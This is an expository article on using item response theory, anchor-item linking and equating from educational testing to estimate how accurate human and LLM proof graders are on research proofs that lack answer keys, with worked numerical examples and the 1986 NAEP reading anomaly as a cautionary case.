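# Estimating how accurate graders are on tasks too hard to grade, using linking and equating from educational testing

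## Why a grader's accuracy is unknown on the hardest items, and how test theory might estimate it

Linking is a family of statistical methods for relating the scores of one test to those of another. Testing agencies use it to make results comparable when two groups of pupils take different tests, or when this year's test turns out harder than last year's. The strictest form, equating, makes the scores on two tests of the same content and difficulty interchangeable. Much of this work uses models that treat a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty as separate quantities, which lets an agency estimate how a pupil would have done on questions they never saw.

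People and AI systems now grade work that nobody available can reliably mark right or wrong, such as a long research proof or an argument that an AI system is safe. On easier work, we can measure a grader's accuracy by comparing the grader's verdicts with a key, meaning the trusted correct verdict for each answer (machine-learning papers often call it a gold label). The hardest work has no key, so we can't count the grader's mistakes. Linking and equating, which come from educational testing, might help us predict a grader's accuracy on this work from the same grader's accuracy on items that do have keys.

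A panel of mathematicians and large language models (LLMs) might judge proofs ranging from school exercises to research papers. Answer keys are plentiful for the easier proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges labelled each LLM-written proof correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain.

Only some research proofs have an answer key. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete certificates for 42% of the results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The rest have no key until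 somebody formalises or referees them. OpenAI promised further formalisations in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, so a proof that can't be graded this month may have a key next month.

Some research-level items can therefore be graded. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes research-level test sets whose questions have a final answer or require a Lean proof. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research questions, goes further by providing keys for whole written proofs. In its second round, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) drops one of the four AI systems, whose proofs each contained a large number of errors, and keeps 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Items like these are valuable because they are harder than olympiad proofs, but there are very few of them, and they include only research proofs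 for which a key could be obtained.

An answer key could also record whether a theorem is true, whether its Lean statement is faithful, or whether its written proof is sound, and a panel has to settle beforehand which of these its verdicts are about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because the natural numbers in Lean include 0 and three zeros satisfy the equation. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that even when the formal statement is right, a successful Lean proof does not show that the written proof was sound, since an AI translator may have changed the argument. A grader can be right to reject a written proof with a gap in it even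 though the theorem is true.

### Why a key may be missing

Some proofs have no answer key because they are too hard. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes how one wrong intermediate claim can make a proof unsound even though every later step is locally valid and no error is visible on the surface. Proofs also depend on one another. Leech and colleagues mention a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers that relies on two other results from the same OpenAI release, neither of which had been confirmed at the time of writing.

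Other proofs lack a key only because checking them takes too much work. According to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), AI has made papers easy to produce, but refereeing them still takes a lot of effort. Machine checking shifts this work without removing it. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured ten results that OpenAI published with Lean certificates in August 2026. The computer-checked proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes. The statements that a human expert must read totaled only 55.6 kilobytes, but they contained 218 custom definitions. According to Xena, nothing prevents people from doing the remaining checks on many papers in the October release, but they have not done them yet.

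If cost is the only obstacle, the panel hardly needs test theory. It can draw 100 unchecked proofs at random, pay referees to determine whether each is correct, and count how often a grader agrees with them. A grader who agrees on 80 of the 100 has an estimated accuracy of 80%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This method fails when the proofs are too hard for referees to settle at any price, and that is the case where linking looks attractive.

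An item may also lack an answer key because experts disagree about what counts as correct. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point 85% of the time. Some of the disagreement is probably oversight, which a second look would fix, and some may be a real difference over how many points to deduct for a gap. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) acknowledges that there is no objective and easily quantified notion of a proof's quality, as opposed to its correctness.

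The method can apply to disputed items only if they have a correct verdict, whether or not anyone knows it. "Does this formal statement mean what the authors say it means?" probably has a correct answer, even though one of the ten results in El Louadi's study was still in dispute on that point four weeks after publication. "Is this proof elegant?" may not have one, in which case a grader's accuracy on it is undefined. The software will still return a percentage if it is given the majority opinion in place of an answer key, and that percentage could easily be mistaken for accuracy when it measures agreement with the majority.

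### Accuracy, consistency and severity

Grader accuracy is the probability that a grader's verdict matches the key. When the two differ, the mistake is either a false accept (the grader passes a flawed proof) or a false reject (the grader turns down a correct one). These terms are clearer than the more familiar "false positive" and "false negative", which different authors use for opposite mistakes. For example, *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false negative when an LLM accepts a flawed proof.

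Consistency is another matter. The table shows invented verdicts from two graders who each read five proofs three times.

| Proof | Key | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | accept, accept, accept | accept, accept, reject |
| 2 | correct | accept, accept, accept | accept, accept, accept |
| 3 | flawed | accept, accept, accept | reject, reject, accept |
| 4 | flawed | accept, accept, accept | reject, reject, reject |
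| 5 | flawed | reject, reject, reject | reject, accept, reject |

Grader A gives the same verdict every time it grades a given proof, and 9 of its 15 verdicts (60%) are right. Grader B changes its verdict on three of the five proofs, but 12 of its 15 (80%) are right. Without the key column, A would look like the better grader because it is more consistent. Something similar happens with real LLMs. Naik and colleagues asked for three verdicts on each olympiad proof and counted how often all three agreed. In their best set-up, one small model, Qwen3.5-35B, agreed with itself on 92.0% of the proofs in one data set, while its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones) was 85.2%. The gap suggests that the model makes many of the same mistakes every time. Their examples from another model show how this could happen. That model either repeated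 a flawed step and endorsed it or supplied a justification missing from the proof.

Severity is a grader's tendency to give lower scores than other graders to the same work. A grader who marks every proof exactly two points below the experts correlates perfectly with them but never gives the right score. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average grades that an automatic grader gave to 14 LLMs correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones, yet the paper still recommends that humans verify individual grades. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that LLMs were reliable at flagging incorrect competition proofs but poorly calibrated in awarding partial credit, which is another reason to treat whether a proof is correct separately from how many points it earns.

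A grader's overall accuracy also depends on what share of the proofs are correct. Suppose, hypothetically, that a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs and wrongly accepts 40% of flawed ones. If 3 of 16 proofs are correct, as in the First Proof set, the grader's accuracy is about 66%, and only about a third of the proofs it accepts are correct. If 80% of the proofs are correct, the same grader's accuracy is 84%, and 90% of the proofs it accepts are correct. Nobody knows what share of ungradable proofs are correct, so a prediction of the grader's accuracy on them is more useful if it gives the two error rates separately.

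### Item response theory

The usual measure of a grader's or a pupil's performance is an average, the proportion of items they got right. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, note that nearly all evaluations of AI systems use averages this way, and that the practice amounts to classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. An average depends on the items that produced it, so we can't tell from averages alone whether a pupil with 80% on an easy paper is better than one with 60% on a hard paper, and the two may be equally good.

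Item response theory (IRT) starts one level down, with a single person meeting a single item. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each person an ability and each item a difficulty, both on one scale, and makes the chance of a correct response depend only on the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. A pupil whose ability is 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly. On an item of difficulty 3, the same pupil's chance is 0.12. P depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no predictions. The scale's zero point is therefore arbitrary.

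Items differ in more than difficulty. A sharp question separates pupils just above its level from pupils just below, while a muddled one hardly does. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, which multiplies the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

If a pupil's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 0.62 at a discrimination of 0.5, 0.73 at 1, and 0.88 at 2.

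Then there is luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a pupil who knows nothing still scores about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter model puts in a guessing floor, *c*:

P = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(ability − difficulty)))

If a grader's ability is two units below an item's difficulty and the item's discrimination is 1, the grader's chance of grading it correctly is 0.12 without a floor. With a floor of 0.25, the chance is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12, or 0.34.

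### The grader as examinee

The analysis below treats the grader as the examinee and each answer the grader judges as a test item, so "ability" means skill at grading. A verdict that matches the key counts as a correct response and scores 1, and any other verdict scores 0.

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, using 17 LLMs and two collections of pupils' short answers to science questions, for which experts had supplied the keys. They fitted a Rasch model with an added term for how each grader does on each question. The plain model assumes local independence, which means that once ability and difficulty are fixed, knowing one verdict doesn't help predict another. They needed the extra term because several answers belong to the same question, and a grader who misreads the question will tend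 to misjudge them all.

To see how stable the estimates were, they fitted the model to random halves of the data. Grader abilities from the two halves correlated at 0.99 or better. Grading difficulties, which they estimated from separate halves of the graders, correlated at only about 0.79. The difficulties were less stable because each estimate in that test was based on only eight or nine graders, while each ability estimate was based on many answers. This is a concern for the proof panel, which is also small, because the method depends heavily on difficulties.

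Grading difficulty is how hard it is to reach the correct verdict on a given answer, whereas solving difficulty is how hard it is to produce a correct answer to the question. Grading difficulty is a property of the answer, so two failed proofs of the same theorem can be far apart in grading difficulty even though the theorem is equally hard to prove in both cases. For example, one proof might break down in its first line while the other has a sign error deep in a calculation. *LemmaBench* (2026) holds that evaluating a proof is usually easier for an LLM than producing one, and Naik and colleagues report that this view is common. It seems right as a rule, with exceptions such as a rambling forty-page solution to an easy exercise. The labels "school", "olympiad" and "research" sort questions by how hard they are to solve, so they cannot serve as they stand as a scale of grading difficulty.

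The analogy between graders and examinees is imperfect in two ways. First, graders differ in severity. A lenient grader finds correct proofs easy to judge and flawed ones hard, while a severe grader finds the reverse, so the two do not share a single order of difficulty. The models assume that they do, as part of what psychometricians call invariance, the assumption that an item keeps the same parameters for all respondents and on all occasions.

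The other place is the guessing floor, the accuracy expected from chance alone, which is 0.5 when there are two possible verdicts. A grader can do worse than that, because a proof with a well-hidden flaw may persuade nearly everyone who reads it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Accuracy on those tasks could fall well below 0.5. In the study by Cong and colleagues, graders chose among five labels, so blind guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the hardest fifth of the answers in one collection, the five LLMs they examined most closely were right between 2% and 17% of the time. These figures are low partly because the graders' own mistakes decided which answers counted as hardest. Still, a model that forces accuracy to level off at chance could be badly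 wrong on the hardest items, which are the ones the panel needs it for.

### From keyed proofs to ungradable ones in four steps

The first step is to measure each grader's accuracy on items with an answer key, which assumes that the keys are right. That assumption may not hold even for finished papers. Proofs and Prompts reports a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026, which found that about 6% had a central claim that needed reworking. If keys were wrong that often, and independently of the grader, a grader who is right 95% of the time would match only about 90% of them. If the grader instead makes the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key, the measured accuracy will be too high.

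The grader must also stay the same in every session. An LLM with a different prompt counts as a different grader, so a panel has to measure and use it with the same prompt. Naik and colleagues saw the accuracy of GPT-5.2 drop by 27.3% under one prompt, which pushed models towards rejecting correct proofs.

The second step is to put all the keyed items on one scale. If one group of graders judged the school proofs and another judged the olympiad proofs, the two sets of difficulties have unrelated zeros, and a difficulty of 1 in one set may correspond to 4 in the other. Linking methods use items or graders common to both sessions to put the two sets on the same scale. This step assumes invariance, meaning that the common items are equally difficult, or the common graders equally able, in both sessions. It also assumes that a single dimension is enough, so that checking a school geometry proof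 takes roughly the same skill as checking a research argument in number theory.

The third step is to place the ungradable items on that scale. A testing agency estimates the difficulty of a new question by trying it on pupils and scoring their responses, but the panel cannot score graders' verdicts as right or wrong without a key. It must instead use something it can observe without one, perhaps the length of the proof, experts' impressions, or how much the graders disagree. It must then assume that the relationship between this measure and grading difficulty, which it can check only on keyed proofs, still holds for proofs that nobody can settle.

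The fourth step is to read the grader's predicted accuracy off the curve. This assumes that the curve still holds for items harder than any on which the grader has been checked against answer keys. Jo and Wilson argue that current AI systems systematically violate the usual assumption of random errors, because their performance shifts with wording, settings and context. Research proofs differ from olympiad proofs in wording and context as well as in difficulty, so the curve may not predict the grader's accuracy on them.

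The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. In the invented example below, both models match a grader's 88% accuracy on olympiad proofs, which have difficulty 0. The model with no guessing floor gives the grader an ability of 2, while the model with a floor of 0.5 gives 1.16.

| Grading difficulty of the proofs | Predicted accuracy, no floor | Predicted accuracy, floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
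| 0 (olympiad) | 88% | 88% |
| 1.5 (research, first guess) | 62% | 71% |
| 2.5 (research, second guess) | 38% | 60% |

The panel cannot use keyed proofs that cluster around difficulty 0 to choose between the two models (the columns) or to determine how difficult the research proofs are (the rows). Misplacing the research proofs by one unit of difficulty changes the prediction by 24 points in the first model and by about 10 in the second.

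## How anchor items put two tests on one scale

Suppose the proof panel holds two grading sessions. In the reference session, one group of graders judges school and olympiad proofs. In the new session, a different group judges olympiad proofs and some research proofs that have keys. The panel scores every verdict against its key and fits an IRT model to each session separately, a step psychometricians call calibration. The panel can't yet compare the two resulting lists of difficulties, because each has its own zero and unit.

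### Why two calibrations differ

The zero of an IRT scale is arbitrary, as the Rasch model showed. In the two-parameter model, we can also stretch the scale without changing any predictions. Multiply every ability and difficulty by A, add B, and divide every discrimination by A. The quantity inside the model's formula is then

(*a*/A) × ((A·ability + B) − (A·difficulty + B)) = *a* × (ability − difficulty)

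which is what it was before. Every predicted chance stays the same, so no amount of data can show which version of the scale is right. The Rasch model has no discriminations to absorb the stretch, so only its zero is arbitrary.

Calibration software usually fixes the scale by setting the average ability of the people tested to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) points out that the same rule has a different effect in each calibration because it refers to different people. If the new graders are better than the reference graders, the software still sets their average to 0, so the olympiad proofs that both groups judged appear easier in the new list, though the proofs have not changed. If the new graders also vary more in ability, the new unit is larger and the same proofs appear closer together in difficulty.

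A linear transformation undoes both effects:

b* = A·b + B

Here b is a proof's difficulty on the new scale and b* is its difficulty on the reference scale. Abilities transform the same way. The guessing floor is a probability rather than a position on the scale, so Cook and Eignor (1991), in *An NCME Instructional Module on IRT Equating Methods*, leave it unchanged.

### Three ways to collect the data

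In a single-group design, the same people take both tests, so an ability of 0 means the same thing in both calibrations and no transformation is needed. Cook and Eignor consider this design impractical for the SAT, the US college admissions test, because candidates would have to sit two forms, probably on the same day. It is much easier with LLM graders, which can judge both sets of proofs without fatigue. Humans who can grade both sets are harder to find, since many people who can mark a school proof can't referee a research paper.

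In a random-groups design, the agency splits people at random and gives each half a different test. With thousands of pupils, random splitting makes the halves about equally able. With ten graders in each half, the average abilities of the two halves would typically differ by about 0.45 standard deviations (the square root of 1/10 + 1/10), and the calibrations would treat that difference as zero.

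The third design allows the groups to differ. Each group takes its own test plus a set of anchor items that both groups take, and the anchors show how the two scales are related. Programmes that train human raters use anchor papers, whose scores are already agreed, for a similar purpose. According to Cook and Eignor, agencies use this design most, and it is probably the hardest to carry out well. Its quality depends on how similar the groups are, how similar the tests are, and how good the anchors are. Graders can also serve as the link. If a few of them take part in both sessions, the panel can work out A and B from those graders' two sets of abilities.

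All three designs need answer keys, so none of them can place an ungradable proof on the scale, even if a single group of LLMs reads every proof.

### Finding A and B

In the invented example below, the anchors are three olympiad proofs that both groups graded.

| Proof | Difficulty on the new scale | Difficulty on the reference scale |
|---|---|---|
| Easy anchor | −0.8 | −1 |
| Middle anchor | −0.3 | 0 |
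| Hard anchor | 0.2 | 1 |
| Research proof, new session only | 1.2 | ? |

The simplest method, mean/sigma, chooses A and B so that the anchors have the same mean and standard deviation on both scales. The anchors' standard deviation is 1 on the reference scale and 0.5 on the new one, so A = 1/0.5 = 2. Their means are 0 and −0.3, so B = 0 − 2 × (−0.3) = 0.6. The research proof moves to 2 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 3.0. A and B also describe the new graders, whose average ability is 0.6 on the reference scale and whose abilities are twice as spread out as the reference graders'.

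Mean/sigma uses only the anchors' difficulties. The related mean/mean method instead computes A by dividing the anchors' average discrimination in the new calibration by their average discrimination in the reference calibration. Both methods can go wrong because difficulty and discrimination partly trade off. Two items with rather different parameters may have almost the same curve over the graders' range of abilities, and noise in the data can shift the estimates from one pair of values to the other.

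Two other methods therefore compare whole curves. For each candidate A and B, the Haebara method takes each anchor's curve from both calibrations, squares the gap between them at a range of abilities, and adds up the squares over all the anchors. It keeps the A and B with the smallest total. The Stocking-Lord method first adds up the anchors' curves within each calibration, which gives the number of anchors a grader of each ability should get right. It then chooses the A and B that minimize the squared gap between the two sums. If one anchor's curve is too high and another's is too low, the errors can cancel in Stocking-Lord but not in Haebara. The three anchors in the invented example fit a straight line perfectly, so if their discriminations were consistent with that line, all four methods would give A = 2 and B = 0.6. Weeks (2010) describes a free software package, plink, that runs all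 four, so a panel can easily compare them.

Concurrent calibration avoids the transformation by fitting one model to both sessions. As *IRT Equating using mirt* explains, the software treats the items that a group did not take as missing at random, and the anchors link the two sessions. A compromise is to calibrate the reference session first, then fix the anchors at those values while calibrating the new one. The missing-at-random assumption is safe when the panel decides who grades what, but less safe when mathematicians pick the proofs they feel competent to judge, because which grades are missing then depends on how well they would have done.

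None of these methods was designed for small panels. Cook and Eignor report that the SAT's analysts typically had 2,500 to 3,000 examinees per item when they used the three-parameter model, and that some considered 1,800 to 2,000 acceptable. Hanson and Beguin used at least 1,000 examinees per form when they compared concurrent with separate calibration on simulated 60-item tests. A proof panel might have twenty graders. A and B usually come from the difficulties, which were the less stable estimates in the study by Cong and colleagues.

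### An error in A grows with distance from the anchors

Noise in the difficulty estimates can bias A as well as make it uncertain. Random error makes estimates more spread out than the true values, so if the new session is noisier, the anchors' standard deviation on the new scale will be too large and A will be too small. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.24 would raise the anchors' spread from 0.5 to about 0.56 and lower A from 2 to 1.8.

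If the panel uses A = 1.8 and still matches the anchors' means, B becomes 0 − 1.8 × (−0.3) = 0.54, and the research proof lands at 1.8 × 1.2 + 0.54 = 2.7 instead of 3.0. To see why the error is 0.3, rewrite the transformation as

b* = (anchor mean on the reference scale) + A × (b − anchor mean on the new scale)

The error is the mistake in A multiplied by the item's distance from the middle of the anchors.

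| Difficulty on the new scale | Distance from the anchors' mean | Placed with A = 2 | Placed with A = 1.8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The hardest anchor is off by 0.1, which a panel would hardly notice. A proof much harder than the anchors is off by six times as much, and the error always makes hard proofs look easier than they are. Any error in the anchors' means shifts every item by the same additional amount. When an agency chains several links to get from one level to another, each link adds more error.

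The mistake does not affect predictions for a grader from the new session, because A and B move that grader's ability along with the proofs. It matters when the panel predicts how a grader from one session would do on a proof from the other, which is the point of linking. Suppose each proof has a discrimination of 2 on the new scale, there is no guessing floor, and a reference grader's ability is one unit below the proof's true place. The grader's real chance of a correct verdict is 27%. With A = 1.8, the panel would predict 31% for the proof at 3.0 and 39% for the proof at 6.0.

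### What equating requires

Interchangeable scores, which only equating provides, require more than a common scale. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, set out to measure how far tests fall short of one of the usual requirements, population invariance. Their full list has five:

- The two tests measure the same construct, meaning the same underlying skill.
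- They measure it with equal reliability.
- The conversion is symmetric, so converting a score from X to Y and back returns the original score. A regression fails this test, because its predictions shrink towards the average in both directions.
- The conversion is equitable, so it makes no difference to any examinee which test they take.
- The conversion is the same whichever population of examinees supplies the data.

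Not everyone accepts the whole list. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* notes that Frederic Lord, the psychometrician who proposed the equity requirement, did not ask for equal reliability, and suggests that equal reliability is more a convenience than a requirement.

Under Lord's strict definition of equity, people with the same true score (the average they would get over many repetitions) should have the same whole distribution of scores on one test as they have, after conversion, on the other. Suppose a grader has a 90% chance of judging each proof correctly in an easy set of 20 and a 55% chance in a hard set of 20. The grader's expected score is 18 on the easy set, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and 11 on the hard set, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the panel converts 11 on the hard set to 18 on the easy set, and counts each additional correct verdict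 as one more point on both, the converted scores still vary more than the easy-set scores, so a grader who needs a lucky result to pass has a better chance with the hard set.

Differences in difficulty generally cause this. Floors and ceilings make the relationship between the two tests' true scores nonlinear, and Lord thought it implausible that tests related in this way would be equally reliable for every subgroup. He showed that strict equity holds only for error-free tests or for indistinguishable forms, which don't need equating. Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, repeats the resulting joke that equating is either impossible or unnecessary.

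Psychometricians have responded with two weaker requirements. First-order equity requires only that the average converted score be right for people at each true score, and second-order equity requires the same of the variance. In the example above, the conversion gives the grader first-order equity but not second-order equity. Brennan proves that if a straight line relates the true scores on the two tests, converting scores with that line gives first-order equity. IRT conversions are curved, so they satisfy first-order equity only approximately. The approximation is closer when the tests are highly reliable, but a set of proofs can't be very reliable if most graders are close to guessing on it.

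In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden finds an incorrect statistical assumption in Lord's proof but shows that the theorem still holds because scores are whole numbers. He then argues that any two tests of the same ability can be equated after an obvious relaxation of the problem. He had earlier proposed cutting the requirements for equating to two, and Dorans (2013) replied that the ones he discarded are useful in practice and can be tested.

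Most of this dispute doesn't affect the panel. Van der Linden and Barrett argue that putting IRT parameters on one scale only corrects for the different restrictions in the two calibrations, and isn't score equating. Under Lord's argument, the panel can therefore still place school and research proofs on a common scale, but it can't treat a score on school proofs as if the grader had earned it on research proofs. Cook and Eignor say that no equating method works adequately for tests that differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability, and they regret that many practitioners believe IRT is an exception. Linking still assumes that there is a single dimension and that one link is right for every kind of grader.

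### Why anchors should look like the whole test

Cook and Eignor advise that anchors should mirror the tests in content and statistical properties, and should be at least 20% as long as the test. Content matters because groups rarely differ by the same amount on every topic. If the new graders are much better than the reference graders at geometry but no better at number theory, a set of geometry anchors will make them look much better overall, and the link will put the number theory proofs too high on the scale. The anchors also need to vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, their standard deviation on each scale is mostly noise, and so is A.

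A test of 50 ungradable proofs would need at least ten anchors that resemble it, including some as hard as its hardest items. Such anchors cannot exist, because graders' verdicts on an anchor must be scored as correct or incorrect in both sessions. Scoring them requires an answer key, and a proof with an answer key is gradable by definition.

The panel can only choose anchors that come close. The First Proof items are the obvious candidates, but so few of them are correct proofs that they give little information about false rejects. Referees were also able to settle these proofs. If the ungradable proofs are harder to check, they lie beyond the hardest anchor, and the error in A carries over to them with no anchor nearby to reveal it.

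### When an anchor stops being the same item

An anchor item can also fail by working differently in the two sessions. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when test-takers of equal ability in two groups have different chances of getting it right. A difference in overall ability between the groups is not DIF. For example, an LLM and a mathematician may be equally good graders overall, but the LLM may be better at spotting arithmetic slips and the mathematician at noticing that a cited theorem requires a condition nobody has checked. DIF is uniform if the same group has the advantage at every level of ability. It is non-uniform if the advantage changes with ability, in which case it may reverse.

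Item parameter drift is the same problem across time instead of across groups. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that appeared in four US science assessments between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier even though its wording had not changed, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils knew more science.

Drift is likely with LLM graders because an olympiad proof and its official marking may be unpublished during the reference session but in a new model's training data a year later. Suppose this happens to the hard anchor in the worked example, and its difficulty on the new scale falls from 0.2 to 0.0. Mean/sigma then gives A = 2.47 and B = 0.91, which moves the research proof from 3.0 to 3.9. The small change in one anchor has this large effect because the anchor is at the end of the range and so strongly influences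 A.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

In the best-known failure, the questions stayed the same but the test around them changed. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests a national sample of US pupils aged 9, 13 and 17 and compares each year's results with earlier ones. The 1986 results appeared to show that, in two years, reading had got much worse among 9- and 17-year-olds and slightly better among 13-year-olds (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*).

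Officials did not believe the fall was real. NAEP's executive director said it was so large that, if it were real, the whole world would have noticed. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that the results for 13-year-olds and for other subjects looked normal, and that neither test publishers nor state testing officials had seen similar declines. For comparison, in the trend line published by the National Center for Education Statistics, the average for 17-year-olds stays between 283 and 290 on a 500-point scale from 1971 to 2008.

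Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in how NAEP gave the test, but could not tell from the existing data how much those changes mattered. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) lists other differences that a separate review panel found. Compared with 1984, the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the school year, included more background questions, and showed a much wider gap between strong and weak pupils. Jeanne Chall, a reading researcher on the panel, dissented. She thought the decline was real and blamed changes in teaching, including a move away from phonics. The majority replied that curricula don't change that fast.

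To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to pupils in 1988. Pupils tested in the same year should be equally good readers on average, so any difference in results would have to come from the versions themselves. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), by Rebecca Zwick, Albert Beaton and their co-workers, reported the analysis. According to Rothman's *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990), it concluded that reading had declined only slightly between 1984 and 1986 and had recovered by 1988. Most of the apparent drop probably came from NAEP asking the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The published averages for 17-year-olds are 289 in 1984 and 290 in 1988, with no figure for 1986.

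The explanation is good but incomplete. The 1990 analysis acknowledged that the results were not fully understood, and Zwick (1992) attributes the drop "in part" to changes in the order and context of the questions. The best-known advice from the 1990 analysis is "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP took this literally and, as Kolen describes, split into a main assessment that could follow new curricula and a separate trend assessment that kept the old booklets and procedures.

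The proof panel could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it adds longer proofs to the new session, and the graders get tired or run short of context and become less accurate on every proof. If every proof becomes half a unit harder on the new scale, the three anchors move to −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, and the research proof moves to 1.7. Mean/sigma still gives A = 2, but B falls from 0.6 to −0.4. The research proof is still correctly placed at 3.0, but the average new grader drops from 0.6 to −0.4, so the panel would wrongly conclude that it had hired worse graders.

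### Checking the anchors

Analysts usually start by plotting the anchors' difficulties in one calibration against their difficulties in the other. Good anchors lie close to a straight line. If an anchor is far from the line, the analyst looks for a reason, and may drop that anchor and link again. Leaving out each anchor in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them. The table shows these results for the example in which the hard anchor had drifted.

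| Anchors used | A | B | Research proof on the reference scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2.47 | 0.91 | 3.9 |
| Without the easy anchor | 3.33 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Without the middle anchor | 2.50 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Without the hard anchor | 2.00 | 0.60 | 3.0 |

The estimates range from 3.0 to 5.0, so something is wrong, but we can't tell from the table which anchor moved, because any two points lie on a line and each pair of anchors therefore fits perfectly. With fifteen anchors, a single one that drifted would stand out. But if it was one of the few hard ones, dropping it would leave the remaining anchors even further in difficulty from the research proofs.

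Tests for DIF compare groups instead of sessions. The Mantel-Haenszel method sorts people into bands by total score and compares the groups' odds of getting the item right within each band. The panel could compare LLMs with mathematicians this way, but with ten of each there would be only two or three graders in a band, and the test would detect only very large differences. A simpler check, based on population invariance, is to work out A and B from the LLMs alone and again from the mathematicians alone, then compare where the two links put the research proofs. Dorans and Holland's measures summarise such differences between subgroups. If the LLMs' link puts a proof at 3 and the mathematicians' link puts it at 4.5, no single link is right for both groups.

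These checks compare anchors with one another or groups with one another, so they can't detect a change that affects all anchors and all graders equally. In the example with longer proofs, the anchors lie on a perfect line and leaving any of them out changes nothing. Detecting that kind of error takes an experiment like NAEP's in 1988, in which the same kind of people take the items under both the old and the new conditions. This is easier with a panel of LLMs than it was for NAEP, because an unchanged copy of a model can grade the anchors twice, once with the old batches and once with the new. Any systematic difference in its accuracy must then come from the conditions.

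## What rater models reveal about severity, consistency and accuracy

Essays, spoken answers and laboratory work have no simple answer key, so testing agencies have long paid people to score them. Psychometricians call these people raters and have studied the differences between them for decades. Their standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre published in 1989. It needs no answer key, which makes it attractive to a panel grading proofs whose correctness nobody can establish. It uses only the scores to estimate how severe each rater is compared with the others and how well each rater's scores fit the overall pattern, but it does not estimate how often a rater is right.

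### The many-facet Rasch model

Treating a grader as an examinee means scoring every verdict against a key. The many-facet model instead treats the work, or its author, as the examinee and the grader as part of the test. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, write it as

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = B − D − C − F_k

- P_k is the chance that the grader awards a score of k, and P_(k−1) is the chance of the score just below it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of the higher score.
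- B is the ability of the examinee or the quality of the work.
- D is the difficulty of the task or criterion. Proofs may find it harder to earn marks for completeness than for clarity.
- C is the severity of the grader.
- F_k is the height of the step from k−1 to k. Going from 6 points to 7 may be harder than going from 3 to 4.

All the terms are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose a proof has quality 1.5, the criterion has difficulty 0 and the step has height 0.5. For a grader with severity 0, the log-odds are 1, so the higher score is 2.7 times as likely as the lower one. For a grader with severity 1, the two scores are equally likely. With only two verdicts and one criterion, the formula reduces to the ordinary Rasch model, in which the chance of acceptance depends on quality minus severity.

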